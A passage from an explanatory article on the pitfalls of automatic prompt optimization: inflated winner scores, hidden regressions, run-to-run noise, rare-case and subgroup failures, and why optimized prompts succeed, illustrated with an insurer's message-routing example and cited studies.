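| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, about half of GEPA's reported gain on TREC was real, and almost none of its gain on Banking77 was. With 256 items, GEPA's reported gains were within about 3 points of its real gains, and on TREC the reported gain was too low.

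The problem is worse for a developer who already has a good prompt, because less real improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from a strong prompt it had produced in an earlier run. With 16 selection items, the reported further gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

These results apply to the validation scores that a developer gets from an ordinary run. They don't undermine GEPA's published gains, which Agrawal and colleagues measured on separate test sets.

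A larger selection set made GEPA's score more believable but didn't lead to better prompts. Scoring each prompt on more items leaves less of the budget for rewriting. The runs in the table had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, enough for about 40 attempts to rewrite the prompt with 16 items but only three to five with 256. When Hu and Tang raised the budget to 2,250, the real gains on TREC were still similar, at 18.5 points with 16 items, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. MIPROv2, however, chose from nearly the same proposed prompts with either set size, and its real gain on TREC was 5.6 points higher with the larger set.

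The formula doesn't reliably correct GEPA's scores. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted. The prompts in GEPA's pool have already been through a search, so their scores contain more luck than the formula allows for. Fresh examples work better. Hu and Tang found that scoring just the first and last prompts of a loop on 64 unused items removed the average bias.

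The study tested only prompts, on models with at most 27 billion parameters. Much more capable models may produce larger real gains. But if their candidates score differently on many selection items, the highest score will still include some luck.

### Comparing the winner with chance

A held-out set no longer protects against an inflated score once a developer uses it to choose a model or prompt. If the insurer's developer runs several optimizers and ships whichever prompt does best on the test messages, that prompt's test score will be too high as well.

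In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) show how to check for this. They tested 36 prompts for spotting toxic online comments, of which 25 came from several optimizers and 11 were one-line edits of the starting prompt. They divided the comments into eight groups according to whom each comment mentioned, such as members of a religion or race, and scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group where it did worst (worst-group accuracy). The best of the 36 prompts beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points.

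To estimate the gain from luck alone, Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 random resamples of the test comments. In each resample, they subtracted every prompt's original measured gain from its new gain, so that on average no prompt had an advantage, and recorded the largest result. It averaged 2.7 points, so the 1.9-point gain is no evidence of improvement. But on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, and the same check showed that chance would give only 1.4.

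Selecting for worst-group accuracy makes the bias larger, because each group contains only part of the test set. In these experiments, chance raised worst-group accuracy about three times as much as it raised accuracy on the whole test. The insurer's developer might reasonably want to protect the queue with the most errors, but 50 messages spread evenly over five queues leave only ten in each.

Similar problems arise when a developer picks a model from a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports that, in tests modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time. It recommends listing all the plausible winners instead of naming one.

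### Corrections and guarantees

Statisticians have developed corrections for a winner's score. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a general correction that gives a valid margin of error no matter how the candidates' scores depend on one another.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, designed SIREN, a correction for prompt searches. After the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and collects examples that the search never used. SIREN makes ten separate random splits of these examples into halves. In each split, it uses one half to set the candidates' weights, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other half to calculate a weighted average of their scores. It then averages the ten results and calculates a margin of error.

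The mathematics assumes a fixed shortlist, examples drawn independently from the same source as future inputs, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Shipping the top scorer breaks the last assumption, because a tiny change in the scores can switch the winner.

The smooth weights also change what SIREN measures. At the setting Zhang and colleagues used, a candidate that scores 92% gets 52.5% of the weight when its only rival scores 82%. SIREN's result is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, while the insurer would ship only the better prompt. On maths questions from MMLU-Pro, the plain winner's score was 1.4 points above SIREN's reference value when DSPy did the tuning, but some of that gap comes from the different rule for choosing a prompt.

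Zhang and colleagues later compared each method's estimate with the performance it was meant to measure. Across 176 combinations of model, task, tuner and budget, the plain winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average, and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. Both methods used examples the tuner had never seen, which probably mattered more here than the choice of method.

A generalization bound offers a guarantee instead of an estimate. It is an upper limit on a prompt's error rate on new inputs that holds with a stated probability. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, build on PAC-Bayes bounds. For a single prompt, a standard version is

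true error ≤ measured error + √((−ln P + ln(m/δ)) / (2m)).

Here m is the number of scored examples, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and P is the probability that an LLM assigns to the text of the prompt. A short, ordinary prompt has a higher P and so a smaller penalty. There are few such prompts, so a search among them is less likely to find one that fits the examples by luck. The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as future inputs, and that P doesn't depend on those examples.

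According to Madras and colleagues, the bounds in Akinwande and colleagues (2023) were often within a few points of the true test error but needed plenty of data. To get useful bounds from less data, Madras and colleagues raised P by first giving the LLM a description of the task, or a text tuned on earlier successful prompts. They tested this on hate-speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their tightest bound, from 160 examples, was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?" It put the error rate at no more than 46.8%, while the error rate on test data was 11.2%.

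For a prompt with the same P, and a 10% chance that the bound fails, the penalty would be about 49 points with the insurer's 50 messages and about 4 points with 10,000. Optimizers often write much longer prompts. Hu and Tang, for example, restarted GEPA on TREC from a strong prompt of 755 words. Even if each of those words lowered ln P by only 1, the penalty with 50 messages would be about 276 points, so the bound would allow any error rate from 0% to 100%.

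## Which new errors can a better average conceal?

Suppose a test on fresh messages confirms that the insurer's new prompt sorts 46 of 50 correctly, against 41 for the old one. The developer still doesn't know whether the old prompt made the same four errors. The new prompt may have fixed five of the old prompt's nine errors and broken nothing, or it may have fixed all nine and broken four messages that used to reach the right queue.

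### Counting what an edit fixes and breaks

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, count these changes item by item. A recovery is an item that turns from wrong to right when one prompt replaces another, and a regression is an item that turns from right to wrong. Let cᵢ(p) be 1 if prompt p gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. When prompt q replaces prompt p on the same items:

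- recoveries: R = the number of items with cᵢ(p) = 0 and cᵢ(q) = 1
- regressions: G = the number of items with cᵢ(p) = 1 and cᵢ(q) = 0
- net change: N = R − G
- churn: C = R + G

The change in accuracy is N divided by the number of items. One regression and one recovery therefore leave accuracy unchanged but add two to the churn.

Imagine a prompt that sorts 38 of the 50 messages correctly, and two possible replacements that each sort 40:

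| | Replacement X | Replacement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries | 2 | 10 |
| Regressions | 0 | 8 |
| Net change | +2 | +2 |
| Churn | 2 | 18 |
| Errors the old prompt also made | 10 | 2 |

Both replacements raise accuracy from 76% to 80%, but Y is riskier to ship. The insurer's staff may have learned which kinds of messages the old prompt gets wrong and got used to checking them. Those checks would still work with X, but they would miss eight of Y's ten errors.

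Regressions can't outnumber the new prompt's errors, so a prompt that gets 49 of 50 messages right has broken at most one of them. Even churn doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, though. If an accident report used to land in open claims by mistake and now lands in cancellations, it is neither a recovery nor a regression, but a claims handler would probably have spotted it in open claims.

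### Small gains with many changes

Mitra and Mahmud built a prompt optimizer that keeps these counts. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for up to three rounds, and a smaller model, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 Mini, did the tasks. They then compared the starting prompt with the returned one on test items the optimizer hadn't used.

The experiments covered five tasks: deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US law, answering exam questions in six subjects (MMLU), following instructions that a program can check (IFBench), removing private details from requests (PUPA) and solving competition maths problems (AIME). Each test set had only 30 to 66 items, and each MMLU subject had its own set.

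| Task and model | Accuracy before and after | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% → 69.4% | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4% → 73.5% | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 75.1% → 77.2% | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | 81.0% → 83.3% | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o-mini | 40.5% → 45.2% | 6 | 4 | +2 | 10 |
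| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.9% → 66.7% | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% → 65.8% | 7 | 3 | +4 | 10 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7% → 71.1% | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.3% → 50.0% | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 |

On the 49-item hearsay task, a net change of one item concealed 13 changed outcomes with one model and 17 with the other. On MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, 54 items changed for a net gain of eight. The two largest gains came with few or no regressions, so a prompt can improve the average substantially without introducing new errors.

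The counts also help show whether a gain is more than luck. If an edit made no difference to accuracy on average, each changed item would be equally likely to be a recovery or a regression. With ten changed items, all ten would then go the same way only once in 512 cases. With 54 changed items, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 23 would happen about a third of the time.

The hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini changed substantially while its test score barely moved. The starting prompt was one sentence, "Decide whether the given statement is hearsay." The optimizer replaced it with a six-step legal procedure, and accuracy on the validation set rose from 76% to 96%. On the test set, the number of correct answers rose only from 35 to 36.

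An edit can break things when a rule written to fix some errors also applies to cases it doesn't suit. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes ERGO, an optimizer that writes rules from a model's mistakes. On a hate-speech task, ERGO wrote a rule that profanity alone isn't hate speech. The rule fixed many false alarms, but with it the model missed some gendered slurs that a prompt from another optimizer, GEPA, caught. Over eight tasks, the two optimizers had almost the same average accuracy, 85.6% for ERGO and 85.4% for GEPA. But on 113 questions, ERGO's prompts were right and GEPA's were wrong in most of their five runs, and on 84 others the reverse was true.

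ERGO also gives the model that writes the rules some correctly handled examples, to keep it from making the rules too broad. Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 exactly which items its last edit had fixed or broken. In a small experiment on the hearsay task, with five runs per condition, this feedback cut churn from 5.2 to 3.1 of the 25 training items per round, but it didn't make the final prompts more accurate. Test accuracy fell by 5.3 points with the feedback and by 5.7 without it.

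The main results come from a single random seed, so another run of the same optimizer could produce different prompts and counts. The two models are also small and old. The experiment shows that small net changes can conceal many regressions, but not how often this happens with current models.

A developer can count regressions without calling the model again if the tool has saved both prompts' scores on the same items. GEPA in DSPy doesn't save these scores by default.

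### How much of the churn is noise?

Some items would change even if nobody edited the prompt, because a model can answer the same message differently. Mitra and Mahmud set the temperature to 0, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested the same two models as graders of other models' answers. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped at a rate of 2.8% and GPT-4.1 Mini's at 7.9%, probably because of small differences in how the provider's computers process each request. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a study of language models' grammar and translation.

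If a prompt gets a message right with probability p on each run, two runs will differ on that message with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero for a message that the prompt always gets right and 50% for one that it gets right half the time. Suppose the prompt gets 12 of the insurer's 50 messages right half the time and its results on the rest never vary. Two runs will then differ on six messages on average. Recoveries and regressions will balance in the long run, but a single comparison will typically show a net change of two or three messages in either direction. A gain of two messages could therefore appear even if the prompt had not changed.

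Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on IFBench with GPT-4o-mini, and one of 42 outcomes changed. The edited prompt in their main experiment changed ten, though it started from a different prompt. One repeat is weak evidence, and one change in 42 is compatible with an underlying rate as high as about 13%, or around six of the 49 hearsay items. That is still well below the 13 and 17 they counted. However, the noise could be greater on the hearsay task, because the new prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning, which gives an early difference in the output more opportunity to affect the answer.

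Noise can be much greater in other settings. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* (Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbot services by having each sort 3,831 real referrals to an eye clinic into 16 categories, three times. On average, only 66.4% of the referrals got the same category every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 73.5% on its first run and 59.3% on its third. These were consumer services on default settings, working through the whole list in one prompt, so an application that sends one message at a time should give more consistent results.

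Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error in a score:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from changes in a model's answer to the same question, and data variance comes from the choice of questions, since another sample would be easier or harder. When two models answer the same questions, prediction variance is usually larger, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. Wang estimates that on a test of 164 programming problems, averaging lowers the smallest significant difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

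Repeated runs can also show which changes on individual questions are real. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) ran two versions of the small open model Llama 3 ten times on each of 2,000 exam questions. The newer version's accuracy was 1.6 points higher. It did reliably better on about 11% of the questions and reliably worse on 10%, meaning that its share of right answers on each of those questions changed by more than noise would explain.

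Cacioli then compared these results with the usual method, a single run of each version at temperature 0. Of the 329 questions that changed in the single run, 25% showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single run also missed 42% of the 425 questions that did change reliably. The higher temperature used for the ten runs may explain some of this mismatch. Even so, a single comparison can show regressions that aren't real and miss real ones. For example, a question that the model used to get right nine times in ten and now gets right six times in ten will often look unchanged in a single run.

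The insurer's developer could run the old and new prompts five times each on the 50 messages, which takes 500 calls. This would distinguish most real regressions from random variation, but only for the kinds of message included in the 50.

### Failures too rare to affect the search

Suppose 1% of the insurer's mail reports an injury. A random sample of 50 messages then has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no injury reports. If it contains none, a search over that sample cannot penalize a prompt for misfiling injury reports, however many prompts it tries or however often it runs each one.

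The search may even select a prompt that fails on the messages missing from the sample. For example, a rewrite might add the rule "Anything that mentions a bill goes to billing." The rule fixes one billing message in the sample, so the search selects the rewrite. But people who report injuries often mention hospital bills, and their messages now go to billing too. If the old prompt handled them correctly, the search has introduced a new failure while raising the score.

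Even when the sample contains an injury report, it usually contains only one. Misfiling it lowers accuracy by two points, so a rewrite that makes this error but fixes two others still scores higher overall.

Most applications have many rare kinds of input. If the insurer gets 20 kinds of message that each make up 1% of its mail, a random sample of 50 messages will miss about 12 of those kinds on average. To have a 95% chance of including at least one message of a particular kind, the developer would need a sample of about 300.

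Overall accuracy falls only slightly even when a system fails on every message of a rare type. If the insurer receives 10,000 messages a month and misfiles all 100 injury reports, accuracy falls by one percentage point. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes the same problem for routers. If a cheap model matches an expensive one on 99% of requests and fails on the rest, a router that always uses the cheap model meets a target of 99% of the expensive model's quality. The paper suggests setting a minimum quality for each segment of traffic, but notes that good answers can still offset bad ones within a segment.

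### When the average rises and a group loses

Accuracy can also fall for common groups while overall accuracy rises, because overall accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the traffic. If accuracy falls 20 points for a group that makes up 5% of the traffic and rises two points for every other group, overall accuracy rises by 0.9 points.

Cui and colleagues found a smaller trade of this kind on a version of TREC with six categories. They compared a prompt containing 20 varied worked examples with ERGO's prompts, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures are averages over five runs, with changes calculated before rounding:

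| Kind of answer | Worked examples | ERGO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings | 89.9% | 95.4% | +5.5 |
| Descriptions | 89.2% | 92.8% | +3.6 |
| Entities | 81.2% | 82.2% | +1.0 |
| Numeric values | 99.8% | 98.8% | −1.0 |
| Locations | 85.5% | 82.2% | −3.4 |
| Abbreviations | 91.1% | 86.7% | −4.4 |
| **All questions** | **89.3%** | **90.0%** | **+0.7** |

ERGO's largest gain came from discovering the data's odd convention of counting companies and other organizations as human beings. A developer who saw only the bottom row would choose ERGO's prompt without knowing that it was worse on half of the categories. The drop on abbreviations may be due to chance, though. The percentages are consistent with nine test questions in each of five runs, which would make the drop two answers out of 45.

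Choosing a model by its average carries the same risk. In Cacioli's comparison, the newer Llama improved in economics, law and psychology, but in physics about two questions got reliably better for every three that got worse. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training a model to recommend fertility treatments. The method with the best average results did worse than a simpler one on patients who needed sperm injected directly into the egg. The relevant facts about the male partner were mostly in free-text notes.

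Breaking a score down by group makes it noisier, so real losses become harder to confirm. Marchenko and Somov showed this on MultiNLI by randomly dividing the same test answers into more and more groups. Across the whole test, 17 of 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt. When they judged each prompt by its worst group out of ten, typically none was significantly better.

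Reporting only the worst group's score can also mislead. In a test of detecting toxic comments in six languages, one prompt from GEPA raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the lowest, by 6.1 points. Accuracy on German fell slightly and became the new lowest, so the worst group's score rose by only 2.4 points. Developers need the score for every group to see both changes.

### Errors that do unequal harm

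Suppose the old prompt misfiles ten changes of address, and the new one sorts all ten correctly but misfiles one injury report. The new prompt makes nine fewer errors, but the insurer was better off with the old one if misfiling the injury report delays it and leaves someone without money for treatment.

A prompt can also exchange one type of error for another across the whole task. None of Marchenko and Somov's 36 prompts for spotting toxic comments significantly improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments. But 31 significantly changed the lower of the two accuracies, with 14 raising it and 17 reducing it. The prompts mostly changed how readily the model called a comment toxic. A website that switched prompts could therefore leave up more abuse or delete more harmless comments with little change in balanced accuracy.

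In tests of medical advice, the most serious cases can have little effect on overall accuracy. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) asked ten models whether 45 real patients needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or no care. A prompt that told the models to compare each patient with familiar cases raised overall accuracy from 63.3% to 67.6%, mainly because the models got better at recognizing patients who could look after themselves. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, and Kopka and Feufel report that performance on these remained high. But if the models had missed both emergencies every time with the new prompt, overall accuracy would have been about 63.2%, almost the same as with the old prompt.

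Even the score for a single item can hide a harm by averaging it with quality. In Mitra and Mahmud's privacy task, an item counts as correct if (quality + 1 − leakage)/2 is at least 0.7, where quality runs from 0 to 1 and leakage is the share of private details the model failed to remove. An answer with perfect quality can therefore pass while leaking 60% of the private details. The prompt with ten recoveries and no regressions could have leaked more on some items that stayed "correct".

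The insurer's developer could give each injury report ten times the weight of any other message in the optimizer's score. In a sample of 50 with one injury report, that message would then account for 10/59 of the score, or 17%, so a single lucky or unlucky answer could decide which prompt wins. The weight would have no effect in the 61% of samples with no injury report.

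## Does the winning prompt show why it won?

A developer can read the winning prompt even if the optimizer kept nothing else. This is an advantage over training a model, which changes billions of numbers that nobody can read. If the insurer's new prompt contains the sentence "Customers who report damage belong under new claims, even if they threaten to leave", the developer can show it to a claims handler, correct it or delete it.

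Some tools also record how they arrived at the prompt. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAPO, an optimizer in which an LLM runs the application, reads the worst answers, sorts the failures into categories and rewrites the prompt. The paper reports that the winning prompts contain reusable procedures and not just answers to particular examples. ReAPO saves the prompts and scores from every round, so a developer can see which failures the optimizer found, how it revised the prompt in response, and how the score changed.

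One rewrite usually contains many changes, so a higher score doesn't establish that the prompt improved for the reason the optimizer gave. In the first round of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, the optimizer altered an average of 4.3 of the prompt's five sections. In later rounds, when it had feedback on its previous edit, it altered an average of 1.3. If the score rises after the first round, a developer can't tell from the log which changes caused the increase.

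### Description, cause and prediction

Suppose the insurer's starting prompt gets 41 of the 50 messages right. In five of the nine errors, the model picks the right queue but answers in a full sentence, and the metric accepts only the queue's exact name. The other four errors are on messages from customers who report damage and threaten to leave.

The winning prompt has two additions, the rule about damage and a last line that reads "Reply with the queue's name only." It gets 46 right. The developer credits the damage rule, since it is the only addition that has anything to do with insurance, and then checks by testing each addition alone:

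| Prompt | Messages right |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 41 |
| With both additions | 46 |
| With the damage rule only | 41 |
| With the reply line only | 46 |

The reply line produced the whole gain. The model ignores the damage rule, and the four customers' messages still go to cancellations.

Reading the prompt shows the developer what it says, but not why it scored well or which of next month's messages it will misfile. To find the cause of the score, the developer has to compare prompts with and without a particular part. In this example, an accurate description of the prompt suggested the wrong cause and the wrong prediction, because the developer would have expected the damage rule to work. Learning that the reply line caused the gain doesn't reveal the four remaining errors. A developer who has seen all four messages go to cancellations can predict more errors of that kind without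 knowing why the rule doesn't work.

### Training on wrong answers

If optimizers such as TextGrad work because a model criticizes the answers, false criticism should spoil the improvement. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by giving the optimizer wrong answers to learn from. For a multiple-choice question, they marked the next option in the list as correct. For an arithmetic problem, they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the right answer. These changes should have led the optimizer to criticize good answers and ask for bad ones.

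Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tasks: expert-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operations, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is lying. Each run used 30 training questions, three at a time. In the main setups, every new prompt replaced the old one without a check on a validation set. They repeated each setup 30 times.

Training on wrong answers caused no statistically significant drop in test accuracy on any task. Continuing the training for 100 steps didn't produce prompts that led the model to reproduce the wrong answers either. Leaving out the answers reduced accuracy on Web of Lies, but not detectably on the other tasks. On the science and arithmetic questions, even asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples raised accuracy.

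The tests could have missed a modest harm. Each comparison of 30 runs had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. For setups that checked new prompts on a validation set, Melcer and colleagues could do only five runs, which reduced that chance to 12%. In one exploratory test, however, wrong answers in the validation set lowered arithmetic scores.

Their explanation is that optimization mostly supplies general advice, such as to reason step by step, keep answers within a length limit, or avoid answering "unknown". An optimizer can arrive at such advice even when its criticism of a particular answer is wrong. The insurer's log could therefore contain a convincing diagnosis of one misfiled message, followed by a real gain unrelated to that diagnosis.

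### The section that mattered

Melcer and colleagues also divided one very successful prompt for Web of Lies into eight sections. They tested the prompt with each section removed, and then tested each section alone, running every version five times. The third section stood out. It contains an instruction not to accept "unknown" prematurely and the claim that "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

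That claim is false, because in some of the puzzles the clues don't settle whether a character is honest, and "unknown" is the right answer. But such cases are uncommon, and when the model answers "unknown" it is usually wrong. An exaggerated ban on that answer therefore raises the score, because the model gains more on the common cases than it loses on the rare ones. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking".

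The ban came from a grading mistake. In this run, a model graded the puzzles without access to the right answers. When an answer labeled three characters "unknown", the grader claimed that all three were telling the truth, although it was impossible to determine whether one of them was. The next step turned this claim into a general rule that every puzzle has a definite answer. When the optimizer had the true answers, it usually wrote a milder instruction, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The milder instruction was more accurate, but the model solving the puzzles often followed it only partly and gave up early.

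Most of the prompt is sensible advice about logic. It tells the model to keep a table of who is lying, look for pairs of people who contradict each other, and check every deduction. A reader could easily credit the win to that advice. The capital letters in the third section make it hard to miss, but it looks like encouragement to persist. A reader who knew that "unknown" is sometimes the right answer might even mistake the most valuable part of the prompt for an error and delete it.

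The same reader could, however, predict from the text that a model obeying the ban will get the truly undecidable puzzles wrong. The ablation measured only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Removing one section may not reveal its effect if another section does the same job. This prompt, for example, repeats the ban in two later sections. Testing each section alone helps with this problem. A section's effect can also depend on the task. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) removed parts of optimized prompts for several datasets. Removing the description of the model's role raised the score by 0.021 on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, but lowered it by 0.074 on T-Eval, a test of using software tools. Removing the response format instructions lowered the score by 0.028 on SQuAD 2.0 and by 0.084 on T-Eval.

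### Gains from the format of the answer

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated when prompt optimization helps. They ran six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. Of the 72 optimized prompts, 49% scored below the unoptimized prompt. But on one task, HelpSteer2, all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points.

The roughly 50% failure rate is an average over very different tasks. If all 18 runs on HelpSteer2 succeeded, then about 35 of the other 54 failed, or 65%.

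Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimization helps only when a task rewards a form of output that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. The insurer's reply line is a simple case, because the model could always write just the queue's name but didn't until the prompt included that instruction. If they are right, optimization gains little when the model already uses the right format or can't produce it.

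The account would explain why very different optimizers all succeed on the same task, since any of them might find the format by chance. But the evidence from Haiku is one successful task out of four. The success also wasn't repeated on Amazon's Nova Lite, where five of the six methods scored below the unoptimized prompt on HelpSteer2, though four of the six scored above it on a different task. This is compatible with the account, because models differ in their default formats. That difference also means developers can't tell from a prompt's text whether a formatting instruction mattered, because that depends on what the model would have done without it.

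Other experiments support the account in part. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports an extreme case with small models, where optimizing the prompt raised the accuracy of structured output from 0% to 34%. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on competition maths with two newer models. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. They attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to answers that the scoring program could now read, and Qwen's to more answers being correct. They present these as interpretations, not proven causes, but the difference suggests that similar gains on the same test may need different explanations.

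Sorting winning prompts by their content isn't enough to show why they won. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, examine what optimized prompts for chess puzzles contain. In their test, a model loses the point if it picks a bad move or writes a good move in a form the program can't read. With the starting prompt, one model's moves were illegal 9% of the time even though the request listed every legal move, and Lesort and colleagues suspect that bad formatting is part of the cause. If a winning prompt is full of chess advice, some of its gain might still come from a line about how to write the move.

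### Patterns in thousands of edits

A developer could look for causes across many logs instead of one. For *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy's MIPROv2, covering five models and eleven benchmarks. For each pair, they recorded the change in accuracy and the kind of edit. GPT-4o scored the prompts on features such as clarity and irrelevant content, and a program searched the added text for typical phrases.

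A plain comparison of edits with and without a feature would be misleading, because optimizers make different edits in different situations. Gong and Wen therefore estimated e, the probability that an edit to a given prompt would have the feature, from the prompt's length, its remaining room for improvement, the model, the dataset and other known facts. They then compared weighted averages:

adjusted difference = weighted mean gain with the feature − weighted mean gain without it

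An edit with the feature gets the weight P/e, where P is the share of all edits that have it. An edit without the feature gets (1 − P)/(1 − e). Edits that were unlikely in their circumstances therefore count for more, which makes the two groups more alike in the known facts. Four differences remained significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons:

| What the edit added | Type of task | Adjusted difference in points | Where it comes from |
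|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or redundant material | Sequential | −6.0 | one dataset |
| Requests to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 | the same dataset |
| Phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" | Maths | −10.3 | mostly one of two datasets |
| Phrases such as "concisely" and "avoid" | Logic | −8.3 | both datasets |

This evidence doesn't justify deleting every "make sure to" from a maths prompt. Optimizers may add such phrases mainly when a prompt is already doing badly, so the phrases could accompany poor performance without causing it. The weights correct for this only as far as the recorded facts capture it, and those facts don't include the full search history. An edit also tends to combine several features, so something else in the same edit may be responsible instead. Gong and Wen therefore call their results associations, not causal effects.

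They also report a small experiment that shows how much an association in the logs can differ from the result of a direct test. In the logs, adding step-by-step language to maths prompts was associated with a loss of 4.8 points, though this result didn't survive the correction. But when they added a structured request for step-by-step reasoning to a prompt themselves, a small model's accuracy on 25 school maths problems rose from 28% to 60%. The model and the wording differed from those in the logs, so the experiment doesn't refute the association, but it does show that the association can't replace a test.

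The patterns also failed to predict success. Gong and Wen combined them into a score for how well each type of task should respond to optimization, then tested it on types they had left out. The score ranked a success above a failure only 26% of the time, whereas guessing would do so 50% of the time. With only five types of task, this is weak evidence about such scores in general, but it gives developers no reason to rely on this one.

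### A search that never looks at failures

Before each rewrite, GEPA logs a written analysis of what went wrong. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tests how much steps like this contribute by comparing elaborate optimizers with a deliberately simple search. The simple search asks a model to write each prompt from a few random training examples, scores the prompts on validation examples and keeps the best. It never analyses a failure or revises an earlier prompt.

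On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA and the simple search both had an average test score of 61.1, compared with 50.2 for the starting prompts. The simple search used fewer than half as many runs as GEPA. In a separate comparison on six standard text-classification tasks, the kind of work the insurer needs, the simple search scored 77.1, and an optimizer that trains its prompt writer by reinforcement learning scored 76.7.

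The tie with GEPA conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task | GEPA | Simple search |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| Maths (LiveBench-Math) | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Removing private details (PUPA) | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Checking claims (HoVer) | 49.7 | 54.7 |

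The tie also depends on a second run on HoVer. The simple search first scored 45.7 there with a small budget, and Chen replaced that score with one from a run about as long as GEPA's. With the original score, the simple search's average would have been 59.6. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

Even so, the comparison weakens the case for reading GEPA's log as an explanation. On the privacy task, GEPA's prompt has 6,074 characters and includes exceptions drawn from particular failures. The simple search's prompt has 1,459 characters and scored higher. GEPA's longer prompt contains more apparent reasons for its success, but a prompt didn't need them to score well. Chen suggests that the exceptions didn't apply to the test cases, but didn't test this by removing them one at a time.

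Analysing failures may matter more on private tasks. When Dumitrescu and colleagues removed ReAPO's tools for examining failures, it stayed competitive on public benchmarks but did substantially worse on specialized company tasks. They suggest this is because GPT-5, which wrote the prompts, was already familiar with the public benchmarks. The company tasks included routing customer inquiries and looking up insurance claims, so the insurer's optimizer may well need to learn from its errors. The developer would then be more likely to find a real cause in the log, but would still have to remove the edit to confirm it.

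### Instructions that stay in the prompt but don't work

A prompt can contain the right instruction and still produce outputs that break it. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) gave the optimizers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad a prompt that told the model to reply with only a single JSON object (structured text that other programs can read), cite its sources, keep the answer short, and admit when the documents didn't contain the answer. The optimizers' metric measured only whether the answer was correct.

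Han and Kim found that in 61 of 63 cases, the optimized prompt still contained the requirement's key phrase. A developer reading these prompts would have little reason to worry. But on HotpotQA, with Claude Haiku 4.5, the outputs broke the requirements far more often than before optimization. For example, the share with invalid or missing citations rose by between 11 and 42 percentage points.

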